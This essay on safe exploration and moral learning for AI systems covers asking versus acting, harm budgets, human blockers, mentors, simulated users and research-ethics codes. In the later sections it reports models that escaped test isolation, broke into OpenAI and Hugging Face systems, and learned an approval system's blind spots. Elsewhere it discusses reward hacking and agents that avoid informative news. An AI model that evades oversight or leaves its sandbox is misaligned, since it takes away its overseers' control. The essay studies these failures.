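Asking people what is right is often less harmful than acting to find out. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, calculate the benefit of asking in a deliberately absurd example that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong borrowed from a comedy sketch. An agent assigns equal probability to baking cakes being good and to killing people being good. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it scores 1 for each cake if baking is good, or 1 for each death if killing is good. Baking therefore scores 0.5 on average, and killing 1.5. If the agent can first ask which is good without losing points, it will score 1 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 2.

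Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had shown that a badly designed agent would refuse to ask. *Cake, or death!*, a forum post on the same problem, explains that such an agent judges its future acts by its present, undecided values. It counts the later cake as 0.5 and the three deaths as 1.5, so asking is worth only 1, and it does better by killing people straight away. The argument against the butchery class contains a similar mistake.

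Armstrong's first remedy amounted to making the agent's learning unriggable, but he found that this was not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and only one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. A reliable source is about to reveal that the right value is the harder one to satisfy. This news leaves cake and death equally likely to be the right value, so it satisfies the remedy. But it lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent will try to avoid hearing it. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Abel and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the right value as a hidden fact about the world, as in an uninfluenceable process.

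Asking is still not always worthwhile. In their other example, a robot can fetch an object from a burning room by a fast route through the fire or a slow route around it, but it doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. By their figures, the slow route is worth 5.7 in either case, and the fast one is worth 6.5 if the object matters more and −11 if the robot does. Asking subtracts 0.5, and they conclude that the robot should ask. But if the two preferences are equally likely, knowing the answer raises the average value only from 5.7 to 6.1, which is less than the 0.5 lost by asking. Their 5.7 seems to omit the penalty for losing the object on the slow route. With that penalty included, asking is slightly better, at 5.35 compared with 5.2 for the slow route.

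Abel and colleagues take comfort that their agent avoids very harmful ways of learning, like performing horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. This is reassuring for a robot with one fire to deal with, but less so for an agent with 500 million decisions ahead. Even a 1 per cent chance of improving each decision by 1 unit is worth 5 million units, so the agent could accept great harm to a few people in exchange. It would need a separate limit on what it may do to them.

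Asking also helps when people differ. Frank replies might be better for 30 per cent of users, rather than having a 30 per cent chance of being better for everyone. A trial would then show that frank replies are worse on average, and the makers would keep reassuring everyone. Asking users before each reply could identify the 30 per cent, if they know what is good for them.

The makers could also ask a panel before deciding on a trial. Suppose the panel is right 75 per cent of the time. If it favours frankness, the chance that frankness is better rises from 30 to about 56 per cent. A frank reply then has the better expected outcome for the person who receives it, so the trial no longer requires an expected sacrifice. If the panel favours reassurance, the chance falls to 12.5 per cent, and the expected harm of each frank reply is 0.75. Testing 10,000 people would still be justified by the same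 calculation, because 12.5 per cent is far above the 1 per cent required.

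## Can an AI explore without causing serious harm?

An agent that will make millions of decisions needs a separate limit on what it may do to learn. *Safe exploration* means exploring within limits meant to keep serious harm rare or impossible. Engineers have developed such limits mostly for robots and computer games, where people rarely disagree about what counts as damage.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

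Researchers usually judge a learning method by its *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent collects than it would have by acting well from the start. They generally accept a method if its average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. This standard permits many early mistakes. A chess program that loses its first thousand games and then plays ten million perfect ones easily meets it, because the early losses hardly affect the average.

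The standard makes sense only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways theorists meet this condition. Some assume that the agent is regularly reset to its starting point, and others that it can always get from any situation to any other. A third group judges the agent only against what was still possible after its past mistakes, so an agent that has made a catastrophic mistake still counts as successful if it does as well as it can afterward.

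Suppose an agent has 10,000 days ahead of it and two possible actions. The familiar one earns 0.6 points a day. The other either earns 1 point a day or ends the task for good, and the agent doesn't know which. If a bad result cost only one day, the agent should try the unknown action, because it would risk 0.6 points for a possible gain of 4,000. But if a bad result is permanent, trying the action risks 6,000 points, and never trying it may forgo 4,000. Trying it is better on average when the chance of disaster is below 40 per cent, but the agent can't find out that chance without trying it. Any rule the agent follows will therefore do badly either when the action is safe or when it is disastrous.

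A company with many users can overlook this problem, because each new user gives its assistant a fresh start. If the assistant's advice goes badly for the woman with the café, it can try something else with the next person. The assistant can recover from the mistake, so the ordinary guarantees apply to the company's average results, but they don't protect the woman, who has only one set of savings.

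### A limit on expected harm

Designers can give the agent a budget for harm. The usual framework is a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of situations, called states. In each state the agent acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with odds that depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost for harm and a limit on its expected total:

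$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the agent's policy, *s<sub>t</sub>* and *a<sub>t</sub>* are the state and action at step *t*, *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost and *d* is the limit.

The weakness of limiting average cost is that a few users can bear all of it. Suppose users may lose an average of $100 each by following the assistant's advice. The assistant meets this limit if every user loses $100, but also if one in a thousand loses $100,000 and the rest lose nothing. Designers can tell these cases apart by limiting the average loss among the worst-off 1 per cent of users, which is $100 in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

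They could also count only grave harms, making *d* the expected number of such harms per user. Even a limit of one per 100,000 users would allow 5,000 grave harms among 500 million users. A limit of zero would forbid nearly everything, since almost any advice can end badly for someone.

The agent also has to respect the limit while it is still learning what causes harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) cites two algorithms that guarantee this. Both need an agent that already knows a safe way to behave, gets a fresh start from time to time, and can observe the harm it causes. The café assistant can't undo a lease, and it hears about losses only if people come back and report them. Even refusing to answer, which it might treat as its safe behaviour, isn't safe for the man who plans to stop taking his medicine.

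### Someone to block the action

A more direct method is to have a person watch the agent and stop dangerous actions before they take effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on Atari games. A person oversaw the agent for four hours, and the researchers trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate that person's decisions about when to intervene so that it could take over.

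When the catastrophes were simple, this scheme prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. An ordinary RL agent, tested for comparison, failed because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network's later training overwrites earlier lessons. An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops seeing examples of it and may forget to avoid it, but a separate blocker doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

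Saunders and colleagues calculated that their method would take too much human labour to scale to harder environments. The rarer a disaster is, the longer people have to watch before the blocker has enough examples to learn from. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to serious harm, and a blocker needs 100 examples, people must read about a million conversations. At a minute each, that would take one person nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

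Robotics researchers have since tried to reduce this work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent learns when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to give back control, while a human can still take over in an emergency. It also describes RLIF, an earlier method that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and doesn't require the human's correction to be nearly optimal. This would be useful for advice, since a reader can often tell that a reply is wrong without knowing the right one.

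But a system that loses points whenever someone intervenes can also gain by doing things the overseer won't notice. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a related problem with a language model that worked on long tasks in many steps. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI warned that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it. The company paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single steps.

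Advice can go wrong in the same way. An assistant might tell a user on Monday that her idea is charming, on Wednesday that many owners start with high rents, and on Friday how to negotiate the length of a lease. A blocker that checks one reply at a time would probably allow all three.

### Preferring what can be undone

An agent could make fewer permanent mistakes by favouring actions it can reverse. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) developed an algorithm that learns to recognise and avoid states from which an agent can't recover alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. If the agent gets stuck anyway, it asks for help. On a set of control tasks, the algorithm learned from less experience and needed fewer interventions than existing methods.

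In those tasks, though, "irreversible" means that a person has to pick the object up, so it is acceptable for the agent to discover a few such states by entering them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe another approach, in which an agent examines the order of events in recorded experience. If one state always comes before another and never after it, the agent infers that there is probably no way back. This lets it learn from past mistakes without repeating them, but the method has no formal limit on regret.

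A preference for reversible steps would often lead the assistant to give sensible advice, such as suggesting that the woman run a market stall for a month before signing a lease. But many of the things people value most are hard to undo, such as having children or moving to another country, and an assistant that always steered people away from commitments would be imposing a value of its own. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since the man who stops his medicine may do himself permanent damage while the assistant looks for a reply it could later take back.

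### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent that learns only by trying things cannot escape the two-action dilemma, but one that can ask somebody may not need to try the unknown action. The previous section described asking as a more efficient way to get moral information. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use it more practically, to find out what a competent person would do in a situation the agent doesn't recognise.

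They call this person the *mentor*. At each step, the agent either acts by itself or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action by the mentor's own standards. Let μ<sub>*t*</sub> be the chance that the action at step *t* avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t=\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\cdots\times\mu_T.$$

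This is a much stricter measure than an average. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe on each decision has only a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 decisions safely.

Asking is no use unless the agent can apply an answer to other cases. The theorem therefore assumes *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If *x* is the present situation, *x*′ an earlier one and π<sup>m</sup> the mentor's rule, then

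$$\left|\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x)\big)-\mu_t\big(x,\pi^m(x')\big)\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The right-hand side is a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. If the mentor warned someone whose rent would take half the café's income, the assistant can fairly safely repeat the warning to someone whose rent would take 51 per cent.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. In each region, one of two actions is slightly dangerous, and the agent cannot infer which one from what it learned in other regions. It cannot ask about most regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks add up.

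The positive result also assumes that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class of rules that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent runs such an algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the most similar past case in which the mentor took the predicted action. If that case is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The algorithm makes few mistakes, and the similarity check keeps any mistake from being very dangerous.

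Under these assumptions, as the number of decisions grows, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help. The total risk can fall even though the agent makes more decisions, because an agent with more decisions to make sets a stricter standard of similarity and asks more questions overall.

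The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. It compares the reward the agent earns on its own path with what the mentor would have earned on a separate path. An agent that gets itself into a hopeless situation therefore gets no credit for acting as well as possible from there. The average shortfall per decision still shrinks to zero, without resets or the assumption that mistakes are recoverable.

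The theorem says little about how soon any of this happens. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bounds on the extra risk and on the share of questions both shrink, leaving out constants and logarithms, only as fast as

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

For a million decisions, this is about 3 per cent when *n* = 1, 53 per cent when *n* = 10 and 93 per cent when *n* = 100. Getting it down to 3 per cent when *n* = 10 would take about 10<sup>33</sup> decisions. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent data beforehand could improve them considerably, but they accept that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Even 3 per cent would be expensive for a popular assistant. If 500 million people each asked for one piece of advice a week, and a mentor spent ten minutes on each referred case, the company would need more than 60,000 full-time mentors.

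The agent must also judge similarity perfectly and see everything relevant about its situation. Reliably recognising unfamiliar cases is an open problem. A conversation also leaves out much of a person's situation, so two people may type the same question about investing in a café when only one of them could afford to lose the money.

The theorem doesn't limit the harm the mentor does. An agent that learns from someone who encourages everybody will become almost as safe as that person, and no safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. This is reasonable advice about surgery, but it is awkward for moral learning, where the mentor's values may be what needs testing. Their agent never observes rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it could never discover that the mentor was wrong about frankness.

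Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result by Kosoy that partly avoids this. If the mentor takes only safe actions, and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can eventually do better than the mentor, at least when it has a limited number of possible worlds to consider. In effect, the mentor does the exploring. In the café example, experienced debt advisers might vary how frank they are with their own clients, within limits they consider safe, and the assistant could learn from the results.

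### Agents that left their test environments

Developers can let an agent make its mistakes in a test environment cut off from the outside world, which is safe as long as the agent stays there. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026, models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the incident took place in July and that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards.

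On 20 September another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported later that month that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reported that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

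OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defences that combine training models to behave well, isolating them, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what they do. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news account of the document, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system fails, the output of the most advanced research models also stops. OpenAI also has its strongest models search for ways out, but concedes it cannot guarantee that a more capable model won't find one.

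A fast halt limits how far an incident spreads, but it comes too late to prevent harm in the first 35 seconds, which is more than enough time for a person to read a cruel reply.

These incidents involved models under test, and in July OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the incidents are weak evidence about how released assistants behave. They are better evidence about isolation, which developers had relied on to make exploration harmless. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually resemble the detailed safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear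 power, but acknowledges that AI models make the same rigour hard to achieve.

### Which harms should the system block?

All the methods above depend on somebody having decided in advance what counts as harm. A constraint needs a cost function, a blocker needs examples of what to block, and a mentor needs good judgement. No one needed a theory of ethics to see that breaking into another company's systems was harmful, and the Atari overseer could see a catastrophe on the screen.

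This is circular when a system is supposed to be learning values. The system can't learn from its own trials that a prohibition is mistaken if it never breaks it. Suppose the café assistant's makers train a blocker on conversations that left people upset. It will stop most frank replies, so the trial will never show that some people are later glad to have been upset. If they train it on conversations that cost people money, it will stop reassurance instead. Either way, the makers have partly decided how to weigh feelings against savings before the trial has any results.

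The best reply is that the makers need only a short list of harms, not a complete one. People who disagree about frankness can still agree that an assistant must not encourage suicide, help someone commit violence or talk a patient out of essential treatment. A blocker could enforce prohibitions like these and leave the disputed questions open to experiment. The list would presuppose some values, but those are the ones the trial would have least reason to test.

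This reply is fairly convincing for acts that are easy to recognise. It also fits how companies already work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI explains that it was concerned partly because of signs that a coming model might reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company could set that threshold without first agreeing on what makes a good life.

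Even a short list needs definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's other safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A widely accepted list can also be wrong. A list of grave moral harms drawn up in 1950 might well have included encouraging someone to live openly as gay. Limiting the list to death, serious injury and similar damage would reduce that danger, and people could still revise it by argument even where the system is not allowed to experiment.

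The list must also specify how *likely* a harm has to be before the system blocks a reply. There is a tiny chance that a frank answer about the café might push a very distressed person towards suicide. If any chance is enough, the system will block almost every honest answer that contains bad news. Setting the threshold at one in a million means accepting that advice to a million people can justify that risk to one of them. The makers would have to choose a threshold before the trial, without guidance from the short list.

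## What can be learned without experimenting on the public?

Before trying frankness on ordinary users, the café assistant's makers can study the records they already have of old conversations, simulate customers, consult people who advise small businesses for a living, or recruit volunteers. All of these put fewer people at risk than a trial on ordinary users. But some of them can only help predict how people will react, which isn't enough to establish whether frankness is right.

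### Old conversations

Suppose the assistant has been sending frank replies at random in one conversation in ten. Its logs contain 900 reassuring replies, of which 720 earned a thumbs-up, and 100 frank ones, of which 50 did. The makers want to know how much approval the assistant would earn if it were frank half the time. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one agent policy would do from the records of another. The usual formula gives more weight to replies that the new agent policy would send more often than the old one did:

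$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a conversation, *y<sub>i</sub>* the reply, *r<sub>i</sub>* its score, π<sub>0</sub> the old assistant's policy and π the new one. Each frank reply counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each reassuring one 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. The estimate is (5 × 50 + 0.56 × 720)/1,000, or about 65 per cent, which is halfway between the two approval rates, as it should be. The formula is more useful when the old assistant was franker with some people than with others, because it uses the chance of each reply in that conversation.

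The estimate gets less reliable as frank replies get rarer. If the assistant had sent frank replies in one conversation in a hundred, each reply would count 50 times, and one extra thumbs-up would raise the estimate by five points.

If the assistant had never been frank, there would be no frank replies to reweight. With 80 per cent approval for reassurance, the formula would give 40 per cent. The true figure would be 40 per cent plus half the approval rate frank replies would have earned, so it could be anything from 40 to 90 per cent. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the estimate always falls short by the expected score of the untried actions, and that a learner relying on it can choose badly even with unlimited data.

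In effect, the formula gives every untried reply a score of zero. If the makers count thumbs-ups, untried frank replies will look worthless. If they score each complaint as −1 and everything else as 0, the same replies will look perfect, because zero is then the highest possible score.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle untried actions: forbidding them, guessing their scores from similar actions, and allowing only agent policies that rarely use them. The last worked particularly well in their tests, but none of the three produces evidence about frankness. A language model seldom gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, but a kind of reply that it sends once in a million conversations is almost untried.

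The logs also contain only the scores that somebody chose to record. If those are same-day ratings, the estimate will have all their faults. The makers might learn more about the value itself by reading the conversations. For example, staff might find that replies they had thought kind are condescending.

### Simulated customers

A simulation can include untried replies and outcomes that haven't happened yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", uses one because people usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. In the main experiment, a customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution has to rely on a shop's chatbot, which can see the specifications. The customer then buys one of three sets or none. In ordinary training, the rater judges the chatbot at that point. In RLHS, a language model first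 simulates what happens next, so the rater knows whether the purchase met the requirement before judging. Because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised, raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, simulated both the customers and the raters during training, with 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task. Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people and scored each decision 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest product that met it.

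| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, at least for shopping.

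Even with hindsight, however, raters see only the results of the choice the customer made. Liang and colleagues report that a chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The rater knew only that the purchase met the customer's requirement. Similarly, an assistant that talked everyone out of opening a café could score well, because raters would see the savings people kept but not the cafés that would have done well.

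The researchers also told the participants what they wanted, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. A simulation might show the café closing in its second year, but the makers would still have to decide how much value to place on having tried.

### How good are the imitations?

Liang and colleagues checked their simulated rater against people in ten shopping scenarios, and its ratings matched the majority's every time. Tests on other questions have been less encouraging.

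Some of the better results concern surveys. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on published results from about 40 countries. Where a group's answers differed from the national figure, the model got the direction right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simple statistical method. (Imam's company sells a simulation service based on the model.) But the model learned mostly from survey answers, and a trial of frankness is meant to measure how people respond to a change. When Imam asked the model about a planned metro closure without giving it a conventional estimate to start from, it predicted that 45 per cent of affected riders would change their behaviour, while the conventional estimate was about 9 per cent. Neither figure can be checked until the closure happens, but it is a bad sign that the model's answers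 hardly varied with the length of the delay.

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave nine models eleven kinds of test and found that doing well on one kind did not guarantee doing well on the others. For an AI that gives advice, an important test is whether simulated people rely on its answers as often as real people do. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) found that even the closest model missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

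Simulated people also tend to be stereotypes. Politics explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that it explained up to 67 per cent of the variation in simulated answers. More capable models were no better. A company relying on such answers might decide to be frank with one group and gentle with another because of a difference that barely exists in real people.

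Simulated users are also too agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and rated the service more highly. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to try a different approach instead of objecting. This supports Cursor's view that users are harder to simulate than computers. It also means simulated customers are unlikely to raise a complaint that the café assistant's makers hadn't thought of.

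A model can reach the usual human moral verdict without the usual human reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the doctor's character much as people did, but rated the whistleblower as more helpful and less self-interested than people did. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four older models agreed with people about familiar moral scenarios but could miss small changes that mattered a great deal. People thought it much worse to campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two similarly.

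Models learn mostly from what people have already said, so they are likely to predict moral reactions less accurately when those reactions aren't already well known, which is when a moral experiment is most worth running.

### Could a simulated customer be wronged?

Better simulations would fix some of these faults, and Popper and Hänni accept that a perfect one could replace a real moral experiment. But they point out that a simulation detailed enough to teach us something new about morality might have to contain a conscious agent, and the experimenter would owe that agent much the same concern as anyone else. Ruining a simulated café owner as an experiment could then raise the same ethical problem as ruining a real one.

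Accurate prediction may not require consciousness. A weather model predicts rain without producing any, and a program might predict what a bankrupt woman would say without anybody being bankrupt. Popper and Hänni claim only that the difference between simulation and reality *might* fade as simulations improve, and today's simulated customers, who hardly complain, are far from that point. Still, simulations are easy to run in huge numbers. If there were one chance in 1,000 that a simulated owner could suffer as a real one does, simulating 10,000 ruined owners would carry the same expected harm as ruining ten people. Developers who took this risk seriously could simulate a single reply to a question instead of a whole life.

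### A few experts instead of many users

Experts can criticise a frank reply before any customer sees it, but their time is scarce. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a way to use less of it. Developers train a weaker model to imitate an expert's grading and use it as the assistant's reward model. This eventually leads to reward hacking, so the developers keep collecting the expert's written comments on the assistant's latest work and use them to correct the weaker model's grading.

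On short stories, the method achieved about 80 per cent of the improvement that came from having the expert grade everything, with as little as a twentieth of the expert's judgements. On plans for AI safety experiments, it achieved all of the improvement with a tenth of the judgements. When the imitation learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the written comments, the assistant learned to exploit it much sooner.

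A twentieth was still roughly 7,500 judgements, which would take a debt adviser 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. Also, the "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, which doesn't get tired or have colleagues who disagree with it.

More importantly, Ye and Benton define success as a high score from the expert. The method therefore assumes that the expert is right, fairly consistent, and able to recognise good advice by reading it. If debt advisers overvalue frankness because they mostly meet people whose businesses failed, the assistant will learn to overvalue it too, and nothing in its training will show the mistake. Silver and Sutton's complaint about "prejudgement" applies here.

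The complaint is weaker when the experts have seen how similar advice turned out for earlier clients. Experts can also give reasons. An adviser might write that the assistant should have asked the woman how much she could afford to lose before it gave a verdict, which a score of 6 out of 10 would not convey.

### Volunteers

Some effects appear only when real people change their behavior for a while. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 consenting ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked the main services.

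The people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the others by a tenth of a standard deviation (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03), about enough to move someone from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw more people in person and did not work measurably less. Among the 442 people who answered another survey two weeks after the study, those who had abstained were still less lonely (β = −0.16, *p* = 0.02). Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader well-being.

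Ratings could hardly have revealed this. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some of those who gave it up began asking relatives for recipes or talking over ideas with colleagues. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT has every reason to click the thumbs-up, but her rating doesn't record that she might otherwise have called her mother. The result does not show whether convenience is worth a little more loneliness. But it points to something the café assistant's makers had left out, which is whether the woman talks to anyone else about her plan.

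The evidence has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Volunteers may also differ from other users. To take part, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the people who depend on it most.

This could matter even more in a study of frankness. Suppose frank replies help 60 per cent of the people who would volunteer for such a study but only 25 per cent of everyone else, and one user in ten would volunteer. The study would find that frank replies help 60 per cent of people, although they help only 28.5 per cent of all users.

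Taking part may also change volunteers' views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a model built to follow strict moral rules came to favour such rules more than a control group did, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. This is another reason to record volunteers' views of frankness beforehand.

### An order for the café assistant

The makers could start by reading the logs, which exposes nobody to anything new. They would learn where the assistant has already been frank, how people reacted, and which situations have no frank replies. A few debt advisers and café owners could then write replies for those gaps and explain where they disagree. Next, the makers could test the assistant on simulated customers to catch crude failures, such as a frank reply that gets the rent wrong, but they shouldn't take the simulated customers' approval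 as evidence that real people would approve.

Volunteers would receive frank or reassuring replies at random only after the advisers had removed the worst replies, so they would face less risk than they would have at the start. The makers could follow all the volunteers for a year and then ask how they would rather have been treated.

If all of this favours frankness, the makers would have good evidence about people who agreed to be studied. They still would not know whether a frank reply is good for someone who never asked for one and doesn't know that the assistant might have answered differently. They can't find out by inviting her to join a study, because the invitation would reveal that other answers were possible.

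## When may people be made subjects of an AI experiment?

The café assistant's makers could run the trial without telling anyone. They could send frank replies to a random half of the people who ask about a risky plan, send reassuring ones to the rest, and compare the two groups a year later. Companies routinely test web pages this way. A doctor who compared two treatments this way would normally need each patient's consent, under rules that go back to the 1940s.

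### What the codes require

The judges who tried doctors for experimenting on prisoners in Nazi camps set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947. The first of its ten articles requires the subject's voluntary consent, and a later one lets the subject leave the experiment. The experimenter must also expect results that society needs and can't get any other way, keep the risk in proportion to those results, and be ready to stop. When van de Poel sorted the articles under the four principles of medical ethics, he found none about justice. He thinks this is partly because the Code responded to Nazi crimes, which made consent and avoiding harm the most urgent concerns.

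Justice became more prominent after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Alabama for four decades without treating them. Public outrage over the study led to the Belmont Report of 1979, which rests on three principles. *Respect for persons* means getting informed consent and giving extra protection to people who are less able to decide for themselves. As Bit by Bit's *Respect for Persons* explains, researchers must get consent even if they think the experiment is harmless or good for people, because the decision belongs to the people being studied. *Beneficence* requires a fair balance of risk and benefit. *Justice* requires a fair choice of subjects, so that researchers don't use poor or powerless people to learn things that will mostly help others.

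Under these rules, a large benefit does not make up for missing consent. The calculation that favoured a trial of frank replies could satisfy the principle of beneficence, but it is irrelevant to whether the woman with the café agreed to take part.

### Can two values be in equipoise?

Even when a patient consents, a doctor needs a good reason to let chance decide the treatment. The usual reason is *equipoise*, which is uncertainty among informed people about which option in a trial is better. Without it, some patients would get a treatment their doctors had good reason to think was worse.

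Individual doctors often have a hunch about which treatment is better, so the usual test of equipoise is whether the profession as a whole is divided. The assistant's makers think reassurance is probably better, but they could still claim equipoise if debt advisers and people who have run small businesses were divided about it.

But a dispute about values may continue after the results are in. Two cardiologists who disagree about which drug prevents more heart attacks agree on what would prove one of them wrong. Once the trial has shown which drug works better, there is no longer equipoise to justify assigning patients at random. People who disagree about how frank an AI should be can still disagree whatever the results are. If their disagreement were enough to justify the trial, the company could go on testing people indefinitely. The company should therefore have to say beforehand which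 result would change its mind, and stop the trial if it gets that result.

A patient may also have a clear preference when experts are uncertain. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, mention the trial that compared mastectomy, which removes the breast, with lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and some tissue around it. Doctors may not have known which was more effective, but a woman could still have strongly preferred one and had good reason to refuse to take part. Similarly, advisers may be divided about frankness while the woman with the café knows she wants bad news straight. Equipoise among the experts would then be a poor reason to assign her a reply at random, though a better one for people who have no preference.

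### Sixteen conditions for a new technology

Van de Poel's framework starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge formulated in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, society may depend on it too much to change it. That is why van de Poel favours gradual introduction, and he adapts the rules for medical experiments into sixteen conditions:

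| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors the effects while protecting privacy, and is able and willing to change or stop the experiment. The organisers contain the risks, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society in, and don't undermine its resilience. |
| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect a social benefit. Everyone knows who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. |
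| Respecting autonomy | The subjects know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body has approved it. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or benefit particularly. Hazards and benefits fall fairly. The organisers undo any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it. |

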